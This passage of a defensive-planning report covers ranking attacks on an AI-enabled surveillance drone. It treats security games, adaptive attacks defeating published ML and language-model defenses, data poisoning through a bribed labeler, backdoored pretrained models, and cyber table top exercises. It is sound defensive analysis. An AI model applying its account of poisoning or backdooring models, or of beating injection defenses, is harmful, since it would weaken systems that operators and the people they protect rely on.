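where cᵢ is the probability that a guard is there. The solution is the set of frequencies that leaves the defender best off after the attacker has chosen.

A guard protects one of two targets completely each day, and the attacker doesn't know which. If the targets are worth 10 and 8, the guard should spend 56 percent of days at the first and 44 percent at the second. These are the same shares as before, but the program no longer has to assume that half a fix works half as well.

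Police at Los Angeles International Airport, who had too few patrols to cover every terminal, began using a system based on this model in 2007. Airport safety experts assigned values to the targets, ultimately based on the number of lives at risk. The police used the system for ten years and seized more guns and drugs after it was introduced. These seizures are weak evidence about terrorism because they involved smugglers rather than terrorists, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on real terrorists, as *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) acknowledges.

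A 2013 trial on the Los Angeles subway provides better evidence. Over 21 days, researchers compared a game-based schedule for ticket inspections with the usual one, and inspectors using the game-based schedule caught significantly more fare evaders. An earlier version of the game-based schedule had failed in the field because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting officers' assigned patrols.

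The drone program could use the same idea wherever it can vary its defense from day to day. For example, a contractor who can recheck only some batches of labels should choose them at random, giving batches that contain launchers a higher chance of being picked. The method is less useful for permanent fixes, which the enemy can study for as long as it likes.

### Defenses that pass fixed tests

Machine-learning researchers have often underestimated adaptive adversaries. They test a new defense against existing attacks, and it does well partly because nobody has yet tried to beat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how the defense works.

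Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past 13 published defenses for image models, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses for language models. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks worked more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attacks that got past all eight defenses tested.

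The study closest to the drone is about printed patches that hide people from object detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing ones, though a few resisted them fairly well. One of the most robust took about 30 seconds to process each image, which is far too slow for live video. It also did worse with printed patches than with digital ones because it tended to mistake people for patches.

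Some defenses remain partly effective after attackers adapt to them. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that reduced the success of adaptive attacks in all six risk categories tested. The guard lowered the success rate from 43.3 to 8.3 percent in one category, but only from 53.3 to 43.3 percent in another. The attackers had only three rounds to refine their attacks, and they might have succeeded more often with more rounds.

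These figures don't measure how likely a real enemy is to succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defense could fail, not how hard it was to beat. Still, a red team should treat a success rate from old attacks as a minimum. For example, the performance of RAND's retrained radar detector recovered against the kind of reflectors in its new training images, but an enemy might do better by arranging the reflectors differently.

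Attackers can also switch methods against ordinary software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), AI agents attacked and repaired five pieces of software. After the original attack stopped working, at least one other attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18 percent. This figure is rough because some intervals covered unfinished repairs and many came from the same continuing session. The attackers also won 115 of 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but that count includes repairs that broke the software.

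### When the enemy can't switch

Many enemies know less than the attackers in these studies. In the web-agent benchmark, adaptive attackers knew the defense's rules and could query the defended system for up to ten rounds. An enemy on the road never sees the boxes that the drone's model draws, so it has to infer from later events whether its paint worked. The second check on the drone's labels happens inside a subcontractor's office, so a spy with no source there may not know about it and may keep bribing labelers who can no longer do much damage.

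If attackers can't observe the defense, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) suggests that a model in which both sides move at once may be more realistic. The guard with targets worth 10 and 8 should divide the days 56 to 44 under either model, but the choice of model can matter when the attacker's gain doesn't equal the defender's loss.

Attackers also make mistakes. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes a US Coast Guard patrol system that assumes attackers favor better targets but don't always choose the best one.

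Other enemies know about a fix but respond slowly. An army that has already bought thousands of camouflage nets will probably use them even if the contractor has retrained the model to detect targets under them. Recruiting a labeler could take a year. Suppose the program reviews its defenses annually and the losses in the earlier example build up evenly over the year. Fixing only A is then better than splitting the effort if the enemy takes more than about seven months to switch attacks. If the program doesn't know whether the enemy will switch at all, fixing only A is better on average when the chance of a switch is below 44 percent. The program won't know that chance exactly, but it can still decide if its whole estimated range is above or below 44 percent.

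Some enemies don't need to switch because they can carry out both attacks. An intelligence service might bribe labelers while the army paints trucks, with neither paying much attention to the other. If attacks A and B were both certain, the total loss would be 18. Fixing A would leave 8, while the 56–44 split would leave about 8.9, so the program should fix the more damaging attack.

Static scores are therefore adequate for accidents, since a tired labeler doesn't respond to the defense, and for enemies who can't see a fix or can't react before the next review. They are also reasonable for choosing the first tests, because testing an attack doesn't change what the enemy will do unless the enemy finds out about the test. The Pentagon publishes some of its priorities, such as the four AI attack techniques that live fire testing must include, but those categories are so broad that an enemy learns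 little from them about what to avoid. The scores become unreliable when the program uses them to choose a fix or to decide what to test afterward.

### When attacks get cheaper

A likelihood score can go out of date even if the program fixes nothing, because an attack that was impractical last year may be feasible now. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues reported in *AutoAdvExBench* that AI agents could break 13 percent of the real published defenses in their benchmark, or 21 percent with a stronger model. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI research agents had devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models.

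A drop in the effort needed for an attack matters especially for niche and custom software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers used to ignore such software because attacking it took too much manual work, and that AI agents remove this obstacle. Much military software fits this description. A working group that rated an attack on the drone's ground station as unlikely because few people would bother to study it should reconsider that rating.

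AI makes labor cheaper for defenders too. In tests by Heldt and colleagues on 209 publicly known flaws, one AI system exploited 201 and repaired 178, while another exploited 161 and repaired 175. The total risk may therefore rise or fall, but the ranking of attacks is likely to change either way, because AI makes some attacks much easier and hardly affects others. Designing an optimized roof pattern takes expertise that an AI agent might supply. An agent would make less difference to an attack that uses mud, which was already cheap, or one that relies on bribing a labeler, who would still risk prison.

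How soon a score needs rechecking depends on why analysts gave it. If they rated an attack unlikely because it would take a specialist six months, they should recheck the score every few months. If they rated it unlikely because the drone's camera can't make out the pattern from its normal altitude, the score should last until someone changes the camera, the altitude or the size of the pattern.

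## Planning by known threats or by possible capabilities

Military planners have argued for decades about how much weight to give their guesses about what an enemy will attempt when they decide what forces to buy. Threat-based planning means preparing for what planners believe named adversaries intend and are able to do. Capabilities-based planning means preparing for what any adversary could do, regardless of intent. A red team can use either approach to rank attacks, and the two can produce opposite rankings.

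### How US planners changed their minds, twice

For nearly 40 years, US planners built forces mainly to fight one or two specific enemies. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 RAND study for the Pentagon, calls this the bounding-threat method. It was a shortcut, because forces that could fight the Soviet Union on land, at sea, in the air and in space could presumably handle most lesser enemies. In the 1990s, planners instead used two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed both threats were larger than seemed likely.

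The Department of Defense officially moved from planning by threats to planning by capabilities in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of September 30, 2001. The department said it could not know who would threaten the United States decades later, but could anticipate how an adversary might fight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) reports that nobody mentioned Iraq when senators questioned Dick Cheney in March 1989, before he became defense secretary. Iraq invaded Kuwait the next year. Cheney could still send stealth fighters, because his predecessors had developed them without knowing where the United States would need them.

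By 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates was planning mostly for specific, current dangers again. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) made competition with China and Russia the department's "principal priorities". The 2026 strategy has separate subsections on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to McBrien's *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). But planners still have to rank the adversaries they name, and CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* notes that the strategy does not treat conventional war with Russia or North Korea as a major reason for the size of US forces.

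Australia made a similar change. The Australian Government's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023) recommended replacing a "balanced force", built for a range of contingencies, with a "focused force", built for the most significant military risks. Defense.info's *The Australian Defence Strategic Review* (2023) describes this as designing the force to meet one actual threat, from China. The review also recommended cutting an order for infantry fighting vehicles from 450 to 129 and canceling a second regiment of self-propelled howitzers.

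They also argued that forces built for the main threats would have some ability to deal with smaller crises, which is the same shortcut. *The Next National Defense Strategy* (Hoffman, 2025) warns that a US force designed for a war over Taiwan might be poorly suited to other crises, so it proposes also planning for a war in Europe. The shortcut is even less reliable for tests of the surveillance drone, because showing that a program can catch poisoned labels doesn't show how the drone will handle mud on a truck's roof.

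Davis calls the contrast between capabilities-based and threat-based planning a "red herring", because nobody would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defense without considering actual threats. He objects to planning around one or two detailed scenarios. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a 2017 essay, agrees that the two approaches differ mainly in the range of threats that planners examine. This is a fair account of how to design an army, but the choice matters more to a red team because it determines whether the likelihood that someone will attempt an attack affects how that attack is ranked.

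### Two rules for ranking attacks

Under a threat-based rule, the drone's working group starts with intelligence about each adversary. It asks whether the adversary can carry out a given attack, whether it wants to, and whether it is targeting this drone or something similar. The group ranks an attack higher when the evidence on these three points is stronger.

Under a capabilities-based rule, the group asks what access, skill, money and time each attack needs. If a plausible enemy could get them, the group assumes the enemy will try the attack and sets the chance of an attempt to 1. It then ranks the attacks within reach by probability of success multiplied by consequence. The Department of War's cyber table top guide also favors capability over intent.

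Planners have three main reasons to assume that an enemy is willing to attack: its intentions are hidden, they can change faster than engineers can redesign a weapon, and finding no evidence of interest in an attack is weak evidence that the enemy isn't interested.

Capabilities can be hidden as well as intentions. A satellite can photograph a new tank regiment but not a decision to use it, so planners have good reason to trust a count of tanks more than a guess about the decision. But an enemy who wants to poison the drone's labels needs only some cash and a willing labeler, so the working group would be inferring that capability from what is technically possible rather than observing it.

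Assuming the worst makes more sense for parts of the drone that the program can't change quickly. A government can decide within a week to hide its launchers, while a new camera for the drone might take years. But the contractor retrains the model every few months and could probably add a second check on labels within weeks. The Department of Defense was also worried about enemies it might face decades later, whereas a working group can revise its test plan every year.

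How much a lack of evidence lowers the estimated chance of an attack depends on how likely intelligence officers were to notice a real plan. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that an enemy is planning an attack, and they never report plans that don't exist. If they would notice a real plan 20 percent of the time and they see nothing, the chance that there is a plan falls only to 44 percent. If they would notice it 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 9 percent. A lack of reports is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how often a real plan would have produced one.

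Davis adds another reason not to rank by apparent likelihood. A war may be improbable because the United States is ready to fight it, so a planner who cuts the forces prepared for that war because it is improbable could make it more likely. Similarly, an enemy may have ignored the drone's radio link because the encryption is good, so the program shouldn't stop checking the encryption just because the enemy has shown no interest in the link.

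### Problems with preparing for everything

A list of everything an adversary could do could go on indefinitely. Davis concedes that a full list of the capabilities a military might need would be enormous, but he thinks this is manageable because most of them "will come along naturally". For example, the defense secretary doesn't need to tell the Air Force to be good at air combat, and can concentrate on a few difficult missions. This doesn't help the drone program much, because nobody becomes good at detecting poisoned labels without setting out to.

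He also insists that capabilities-based planning has to work within a budget and is not a "blank-check policy". A budget limits how many attacks the program can try, but the group still needs a way to rank them.

Assuming that an enemy wants to attack can also favor exotic attacks. If the analyst gives the imagined enemy unlimited money, skill and access, almost every attack succeeds. Consequence alone then determines the ranking, and elaborate plots that would destroy the whole mission rise to the top. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, critics such as Ralph Peters, a retired Army officer, made a similar complaint about US planning during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They argued that it favored advanced systems such as the F-22 fighter over the needs of soldiers already fighting.

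This is partly a mistake in applying the rule, since a careful analyst would consider the resources and access each attack needs. An attack using mud would then rank well above a two-year plot that needs three insiders. But the rule doesn't set a limit on the enemy's resources, so the analyst has to choose one.

The most serious objection is that assuming adversaries are equally willing to carry out every attack discards available intelligence. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), an essay by Colonel Michael Pietrucha, calls the approach "intellectually lazy" because planners could prepare for a collection of capabilities instead of studying a real opponent. If a reliable source reports that an enemy has started recruiting labelers, the group would be foolish to leave its ranking unchanged on the assumption that every adversary wants to carry out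 every attack.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators compromise between the two approaches by using a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a facility must be able to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends starting with a national assessment of actual threats, so intelligence affects the description. The description covers the attackers' motivation, intent and capabilities, including their numbers, weapons and computer skills, and any help from insiders.

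The authority also decides which threats to leave out. The IAEA expects some to be "beyond the design basis", and the state, rather than the plant's operator, has the main responsibility for countering those. Officials set the limit by weighing caution against cost and the effect on operations. They can also set different threats for different facilities, so that those where an attack would do more harm have to meet a tougher standard.

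The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its design basis threat in April 2003 in response to the September 11 attacks. This threat description specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, according to *Nuclear Power*, 2006 testimony from GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The commission then uses mock attacks to test nuclear plants' security.

For the drone, a design basis threat might describe three attackers:

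- a labeler with a valid password who can falsify 2 percent of the launcher labels
- a team of three engineers who have a stolen copy of the vision model and six months to study it
- an army unit that can paint, cover or imitate any vehicle on the road

The red team would play each of these attackers in turn. The working group wouldn't have to estimate whether a real labeler would take a bribe, and it could leave out a plot involving several labelers. The authority would also need to define "withstand", because the model makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. For example, the authority might require the drone to find at least 85 percent of launchers during each attack.

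Someone still has to guess what enemies will do, but now it is an authority that may have better intelligence than the contractor. The authority may also come under pressure to describe a weaker attacker. The nuclear industry objected to some of the weapons the commission's staff had proposed, and the commission changed parts of the threat. Its officials said they made the changes after further analysis of intelligence. GAO found that the process made the changes appear to reflect what the industry thought was reasonable and feasible to defend against. Similarly, a drone contractor who would have to pay for a second check on every label has an interest in removing the bribed labeler from the threat description. The authority should therefore set the threat before asking what the defense would cost, and record the reason for any later change.

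### Attacker tiers

Analysts can also describe several levels of attacker instead of drawing one line. These levels, or tiers, usually reflect an attacker's skill, money and access. A simple version for the drone might look like this:

| Tier | Attacker | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A militia with ordinary materials and no knowledge of the model | Mud, netting, plywood decoys |
| 2 | An army with a few machine-learning engineers and a substitute model | Printed patterns designed for vehicle detectors |
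| 3 | An intelligence service with years to prepare | Bribed labelers, backdoors in a supplier's model |

The program would test tier 1 attacks first, because attackers in the higher tiers can use them too. It would then choose the highest tier to test based on the consequence of the attack. The drone might have to resist attacks up to tier 3 if they hide every launcher, but only tier 1 attacks if they hide a single truck. Results are also easy to report, since a commander can understand that a militia is able to defeat the drone, even without an estimate of the chance that one will try.

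Tiers work badly when skill, money and access don't rise together. A militia member whose cousin works for the labeling subcontractor has tier 3 access but almost no technical skill. If the program tests only tier 1 attacks, it will miss what the cousin could do. Rating access separately from skill and money can reduce this problem, but the table then becomes a grid and the order of testing is less obvious.

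### Decoys and a backdoor

Two attacks on the drone show how much the choice of rule matters. In the cheap attack, an enemy parks plywood launchers beside the road to swamp the analysts with false alarms. Nobody has reported an adversary planning this. In the expensive attack, an enemy hides a backdoor in a pretrained vision model and publishes the model for contractors to use. Intelligence officers know that an adversary is developing such a backdoor. All the numbers in this example are invented.

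| | Plywood decoys | Backdoor in a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the enemy | A few thousand dollars | Two years of specialists' work |
| Success probability | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mission capability lost | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| **Expected loss, assuming an attempt** | **16 percent** | **6 percent** |
| Chance of an attempt, judged from intelligence | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Expected loss, using intelligence** | **1.6 percent** | **5.4 percent** |

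Testers would start with the decoys under the capabilities-based rule and with the backdoor under the threat-based rule. Ranking the attacks by tier also puts the decoys first, because any enemy can build them. A design basis threat would determine which attack to test first only if the authority had left one of them out of it.

The least reliable number in the table is the 0.1 chance of a decoy attempt, which is based on a lack of reports. If the chance of a backdoor attempt is 0.9, decoys should be tested first whenever the chance of a decoy attempt is above about 0.34. If the group would have estimated that chance at 0.5 before checking the intelligence, the lack of reports would bring it below 0.34 only if intelligence officers would notice preparations about half the time or more. They probably wouldn't notice them that often, because an army can build plywood launchers in a few days.

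A two-year project to build a backdoor involves more people and payments than a cheap attack, so officers are more likely to notice it. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against an expensive attack than against a cheap one. A sensible compromise is to start with the capabilities-based order and move an attack up when there is good evidence that an enemy wants to use it. The group should move an attack down for lack of evidence only if officers would probably have noticed the preparations.

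Several other facts could change the order:

- **The source of the contractor's model.** If the contractor started with a model that the adversary is known to have tampered with, the backdoor's success probability might rise to 0.5. It would then come first under both rules. If the contractor trained its model from scratch, this attack is impossible.
- **The adversary's target.** The team developing the backdoor may be interested in face recognition at airports. If the chance of an attempt against the drone is only 0.2, the backdoor's expected loss falls to 1.2 percent, below the 1.6 percent for decoys.
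- **The analysts' speed.** If the analysts could check each alert in 10 minutes instead of 20, they might keep up with the decoys, and the backdoor would come first under both rules.
- **New evidence about decoys.** A photograph of plywood launchers at an enemy depot would put the decoys first under both rules.

The contractor's engineers need only an afternoon to look up where their model came from, and a supervisor can time the analysts without using any red-team days. The program should do both before requesting more intelligence about the enemy.

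## Cyber table top exercises for AI-enabled weapon systems

To rank attacks on a weapon, a working group needs to know how the weapon works, how people use it and how someone might attack it. Few people know all three. A cyber table top is an exercise that brings people with each kind of knowledge into one room for a few days, without touching the real system. One team explains how it would carry out a mission, another describes cyber attacks that could stop the mission, and together they rate each attack.

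The Department of Defense (2018) published its first guide to cyber table top exercises in July 2018. It later refined the method with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, according to the department's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation*. In version 3.1 of the guide, from March 2026, the Department of War (2026) describes the exercise as cheaper than other mission-based cyber risk assessments and "highly effective" for deciding what cyber tests should cover. The guide is for weapons and networks in general, so a team has to adapt it for a machine-learning model.

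### Three teams and four steps

The control team leads the exercise. The operational team plans the mission and consists of the system's users, maintainers, defenders and engineers. The opposing team plans the attacks and usually has four to eight members, such as penetration testers. One person can serve on more than one team. The exercise has four steps:

1. **Preparation (30 to 60 days).** The control team chooses a mission, decides which systems are in scope, collects technical documents and drafts the rating scales.
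2. **Exercise (3 to 5 days).** After some briefings, the opposing team presents its attacks one at a time. Everyone discusses whether each would work and what the operators would do about it.
3. **Analysis (30 to 60 days).** A smaller group turns the notes into a table with one row per attack, usually over three meetings of up to three days each, and plots the attacks on a risk matrix.
4. **Reporting.** The control team sets priorities and briefs the program's leaders.

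Unlike most war games, the exercise has no moves and countermoves, so it doesn't show how an enemy would react to a fix unless someone asks.

Describing and debating one attack takes up to 20 minutes on average, so a three-day exercise with six hours of discussion a day can cover about 54 attacks. The STRIDE diagram of the surveillance drone produced 83 prompts, and some of those lead to several attacks. The leader of the opposing team therefore has to leave out some attacks before anyone rates them. The Department of War calls this leader's role the most important in the exercise and describes the attacks chosen as a representative set of plausible attacks rather than a complete list.

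### The drone over Mordor

In the guide's example, a unit has to watch a terrorist training camp called Mordor for 24 hours, in case a leader called Sauron visits. Only two of its four drones are working. They take six-hour turns over the camp and return to a base called the Shire for maintenance. The opposing team has to keep the unit from getting useful video of Sauron. It can tamper with the supply chain, trick people or use an insider, but physical attacks and jamming are out of scope.

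The operational team rates each attack's effect on the mission from 1 to 5. The Department of War gives this sample scale, which each program should adapt:

| Impact | Mission status | Delay | System performance | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not capable | Over 2.5 hours | Severe or total loss | Classified |
| 4 | Not capable to partially capable | 1 to 2.5 hours | Major loss | Sensitive but unclassified, or new technology |
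| 3 | Partially capable | 30 to 60 minutes | Partial loss | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Partially to fully capable | 5 to 30 minutes | Marginal loss | Public |
| 1 | Fully capable | Under 5 minutes | No loss | None |

The drone schedule has no slack. Each drone has to cover two of the four turns, and repairing a failed one takes 18 hours. An attacker who grounds one drone by faking a fault could therefore leave the camp unwatched for up to 12 hours. If the team counts that gap as a delay, the attack scores a 5.

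Likelihood also gets a rating from 1 to 5. The sample rubric is a grid combining the cost or effort of an attack with its chance of success, so an attack that takes little of either and will probably work rates higher than one that takes a lot and probably won't. The opposing team's leader has to explain each rating in writing, in more detail than a word like "easy."

Analysts divide attacks into access, pivots and effects. An access attack gets the enemy into a system, a pivot moves the enemy from that system to another, and an effect does the damage. Access and pivots usually go in a separate table without impact ratings, because they don't harm the mission by themselves. Each row has a code such as M5A1V1, which stands for the opposing team's fifth mission, first attack and first variant. Keeping the steps separate lets analysts reuse one access row for several effects and look for a fix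 for each step.

The analysts then plot the attacks on NIST's five-by-five matrix, which has the same flaws as other risk matrices. For each attack, they recommend that the program test it, accept the risk, fix the weakness or do further analysis.

### What attackers could target

The exercise is meant to identify what attackers could target to hurt the mission, "rather than focusing on what analysts believe a specific adversary is targeting". This is close to the capabilities-based rule for ranking attacks. If intelligence is scarce or time is short, the team can assume a highly capable attacker. In one sample assumption, the attacker has expert knowledge of the system. In another, the attacker has only basic knowledge, a state's resources, and access to the supply chain. A team analyzing a vision model should also decide whether the attacker has a copy of the model or its training images.

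The likelihood rating is therefore mostly a judgment about how likely the attack is to succeed. The Department of War states explicitly that it is not the chance that an enemy will attempt the attack. However, the rating includes cost, so it slightly reflects that chance, since enemies tend to prefer cheap attacks.

The guide isn't entirely consistent about whether likelihood includes the attacker's motive. An appendix lists motive as a factor, then says analysts typically don't assess the threat unless they have dedicated intelligence support. The main text also advises testers to concentrate on attacks that someone has both the capability and the intent to carry out. A commander who sees a 4 on the likelihood axis could easily think the enemy will probably try the attack. Labeling the axis "feasibility" would help prevent that misreading.

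Another solution is to rate the evidence about enemies separately. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a briefing by a Pentagon cyber-testing official, gives an invented example from Air Force testers. The terminals in an emergency-vehicle network have disabled USB ports filled with epoxy. The ports get a technical rating of 1 out of 5, because an attack through them isn't possible, but a threat rating of 4, because the adversary is good at such attacks. Averaging the two ratings would hide the fact that a skilled enemy has no way in through the ports.

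### Changing the exercise for machine learning

A cyber table top can cover attacks on a model, but a team relying on the standard checklists would probably miss many of them. The Department of War lists what engineers should explain about a system before the exercise, including its software versions, ports, protocols and maintenance. For a vision model, they should also explain where the training images and labels come from, who can change them, and who can replace the weights (the numbers learned in training). The label files, image archive and stored weights are access points.

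The timeline also has to start earlier, at data collection, and include every retraining. Analysts record when each attack happens during the Mordor mission, which lasts about 25 hours, but someone who poisons labels has to start months before takeoff. The opposing team also plans only cyber attacks, so paint and decoys may never come up unless the control team adds them to the scope.

The suggested participants include operators, maintainers, safety experts and penetration testers, but no data scientists. An exercise on an AI-enabled drone needs at least two. One should have helped train the model, and the other should have experience attacking models. Someone who manages the labelers should also attend, because the engineers may not know whether anyone checks the labels. The Department of War suggests inviting academics with cyber certifications, but an expert on data poisoning may not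 have one.

A cyber table top exercise can leave some questions open even when the right people take part. An engineer can tell from a network diagram whether a maintenance laptop connects to the flight computer, but nobody can tell from a diagram what a model will do after someone falsifies 2 percent of its training labels. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI components have unknown performance in untested scenarios.

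Experts asked for a score will usually give a number even when they lack evidence for it. If the score depends on an experiment that nobody has run, they should enter a range and recommend a test. They may be able to run the experiment before the main exercise. The Department of War suggests holding the opening briefings two to four weeks ahead, which could be long enough for a data scientist to flip some training labels, retrain the model and bring the results.

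The Pentagon has planned official advice on this subject. In July 2025, Standard announced an online Appendix M to the department's cyber testing guidebook, covering AI-enabled systems and due that August. As of early December 2026, no public copy appears to be available, although the department may have released one on a restricted site. The March 2026 table top guide refers teams to Appendix L for specialized equipment such as control systems, but doesn't mention Appendix M. (The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems is a separate document.)

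### A bribed labeler in the tables

Suppose the drones over Mordor carry a vision model that points the camera at any vehicle of the type Sauron uses. The opposing team proposes bribing a labeler to mark those vehicles as empty road. The probabilities below are the invented ones from the attack tree for poisoned launcher labels, and each assumes the earlier steps worked. For simplicity, the likelihood ratings are these probabilities converted with NIST's percentage bands, and they ignore cost.

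| | Access | Pivot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | M1A1V1 | M2A1V1 | M5A1V1 |
| **Attack** | A spy bribes a labeler | The false labels enter a retrained model, which the contractor loads onto the drones | The model ignores Sauron's vehicle |
| **Timing** | Six months before the mission | Three months before | When Sauron arrives |
| **Assumption** | The labeler handles images of this vehicle type | The contractor's checks and final test both miss the problem | Operators rely on the model to find the vehicle |
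| **Chance of success** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Likelihood** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Impact** | Not rated | Not rated | 5 |
| **Recommendation** | Analyze further: ask how the subcontractor vets its staff | Test: plant false labels and see who notices | Test: flip labels, retrain and count the misses |

The pivot is unusual because the contractor's own update carries the damage from the label files to the aircraft without any action by the attacker, so software that watches for intruders moving through the network would probably not detect it.

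The attack's place on the matrix depends on how the analysts treat the earlier steps. If they assume the attacker already has access, they plot the effect with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, which is very high risk. If they use the lowest likelihood rating of the three steps, the likelihood is 3 and the risk is high. If they multiply the probabilities, the result is about 0.10, which corresponds to a likelihood rating of 2 and moderate risk.

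All three approaches fit the guide, because adjusting for access is optional and the Department of War doesn't set a formula. Multiplying is the best choice here, because the attack needs every step to work. Whichever approach the control team prefers, it should choose before anyone sees the ratings and use the same one for every attack.

The impact score is just as debatable. The 5 depends on operators not searching the video themselves, which fits the guide's assumption that they have "full trust" in the system. But the model still works on every other type of vehicle, so a rater could call this a marginal loss of performance and score the impact as 2. With a likelihood of 2, that would reduce the risk from moderate to low.

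Scoring gets harder if the attack only changes the error rate. Suppose the poisoned model misses Sauron's vehicle half the time. If analysts consider only what happens once that model is on the drones, they could call this an even chance of a failed mission (likelihood 3, impact 5, high risk) or a near-certain partial loss (likelihood 5, impact 3, moderate risk). They shouldn't count the miss rate in both scores.

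It makes sense for likelihood to cover whether the poisoned model reaches the drones, and for impact to cover how its errors affect the mission. The operational team could then add a column to the impact scale for the chance of getting useful video, which testers could estimate from experiments. For example, a score of 5 could mean a chance of less than 25 percent.

The exercise also treats each attack separately, and the control team combines attacks into longer scenarios only when it writes the report. The exercise can therefore underrate attacks that overload the analysts only in combination. The operational team should say during the exercise how many false alarms it can handle, so that someone can look for such combinations.

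### Rehearsing the response instead

Other table top exercises on AI have a different purpose. In June 2024, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from organizations including the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency, OpenAI and Palantir met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia.

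Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes an exercise in which companies and federal agencies worked through how to share information and coordinate after a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. The results were to help CISA write a playbook. CISA did not disclose what the incident was.

Friedman (2024) reports in *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* that the exercise dealt with incidents that "actually or imminently jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system or systems connected to it. Rehearsing a response is useful once someone has detected an incident. With the bribed labeler, detection may be the hardest part, because the operators would see only a quiet road.

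CISA's approach would be a poor way to choose attacks to test, but it raises questions that affect the impact rating, such as who can remove a model from every drone and how long it takes to go back to an older one. The delay rates a 2 if the unit notices the problem and can switch models in 20 minutes, but a 5 if it has to wait three months for the contractor to retrain. The Department of War already asks the teams to discuss recovery times, so the drone program could cover these questions without a second exercise.

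### Is it worth the time?

A cyber table top needs fewer resources than an attack on a real system, but it still takes a lot of people's time. If 30 people attend for four days and eight of them then spend nine days in analysis meetings, the exercise takes 192 person-days, not counting preparation or homework. A red team of five working for 40 days would take 200. However, the table top needs no aircraft and takes less of skilled attackers' time, and such people are harder to find.

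The main advantage of a cyber table top is that a program can run one before the design is finished, when adding a second check on labels may only require changing a contract. The exercise can be slow for a system that changes often, because the first three steps take about two to four months. The drone's contractor retrains the model every few months, so the model discussed in the exercise could be out of service before the report is ready. The labeling process probably won't have changed, and the program could review whatever has changed with the one-day "mini" version that the Department of War suggests for small systems.

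The results depend heavily on who attends. The Department of War warns about engineers who insist that their design is invulnerable, operators who dismiss attacks as implausible and opposing teams that arrive unprepared. It also suggests ground rules for ending long discussions, such as "Enough, let's move on". These rules make sense with 30 people in the room, but they could cut off the only data scientist, who may need longer than 20 minutes to explain an unfamiliar attack. The control team is supposed to make sure that everyone hears minority views, and it should take care to do so when the system is AI-enabled.

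There appears to be no public evidence that the ratings match later test results, and the Department of War cites none. The most concrete success in the guide is that early exercises identified portable USB drives as a threat that programs hadn't considered. This is decent evidence that a table top can find an overlooked attack, but it doesn't show that attacks rated 4 work more often than attacks rated 2.

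Ordinary testing won't fully answer that question, because testers concentrate on the attacks with the highest ratings. Their results can show that a rating was too high, but they may never test an attack that was wrongly rated low. The drone program would have to spend a few of its 40 days on low-rated attacks to find out how often ratings are too low.

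## Analyzing accidents and attacks together

A cyber table top starts with attacks, but a drone can also miss its target because of bad weather or an outdated model. Analysts can instead start with the outcome they want to prevent and look for every way it could happen, whether by accident or attack. To do this, they have to combine safety and security analysis, which weapon programs usually keep separate.

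### Why programs keep them apart

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents, while security engineers try to prevent deliberate attacks. US policy reflects this division. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the system-safety standard for US weapons, defines a mishap as an event that causes "unintentional" death, injury or damage, which, read literally, excludes sabotage. A separate instruction covers cybersecurity, and the department's guide to protecting AI systems is based on that instruction.

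There are sensible reasons to analyze accidents and attacks separately. Engineers can often use records of similar motors to estimate how frequently a motor will fail, whereas attackers choose when to act. The two kinds of analysis also require different expertise.

Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* that separating safety from security works badly for computer-controlled machines. They see the security of these machines as a safety problem first. Programs usually treat it as an ordinary security problem, so they defend against particular threats, often too late, and neglect the setting in which the machine will operate.

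### Three ways to miss an intruder

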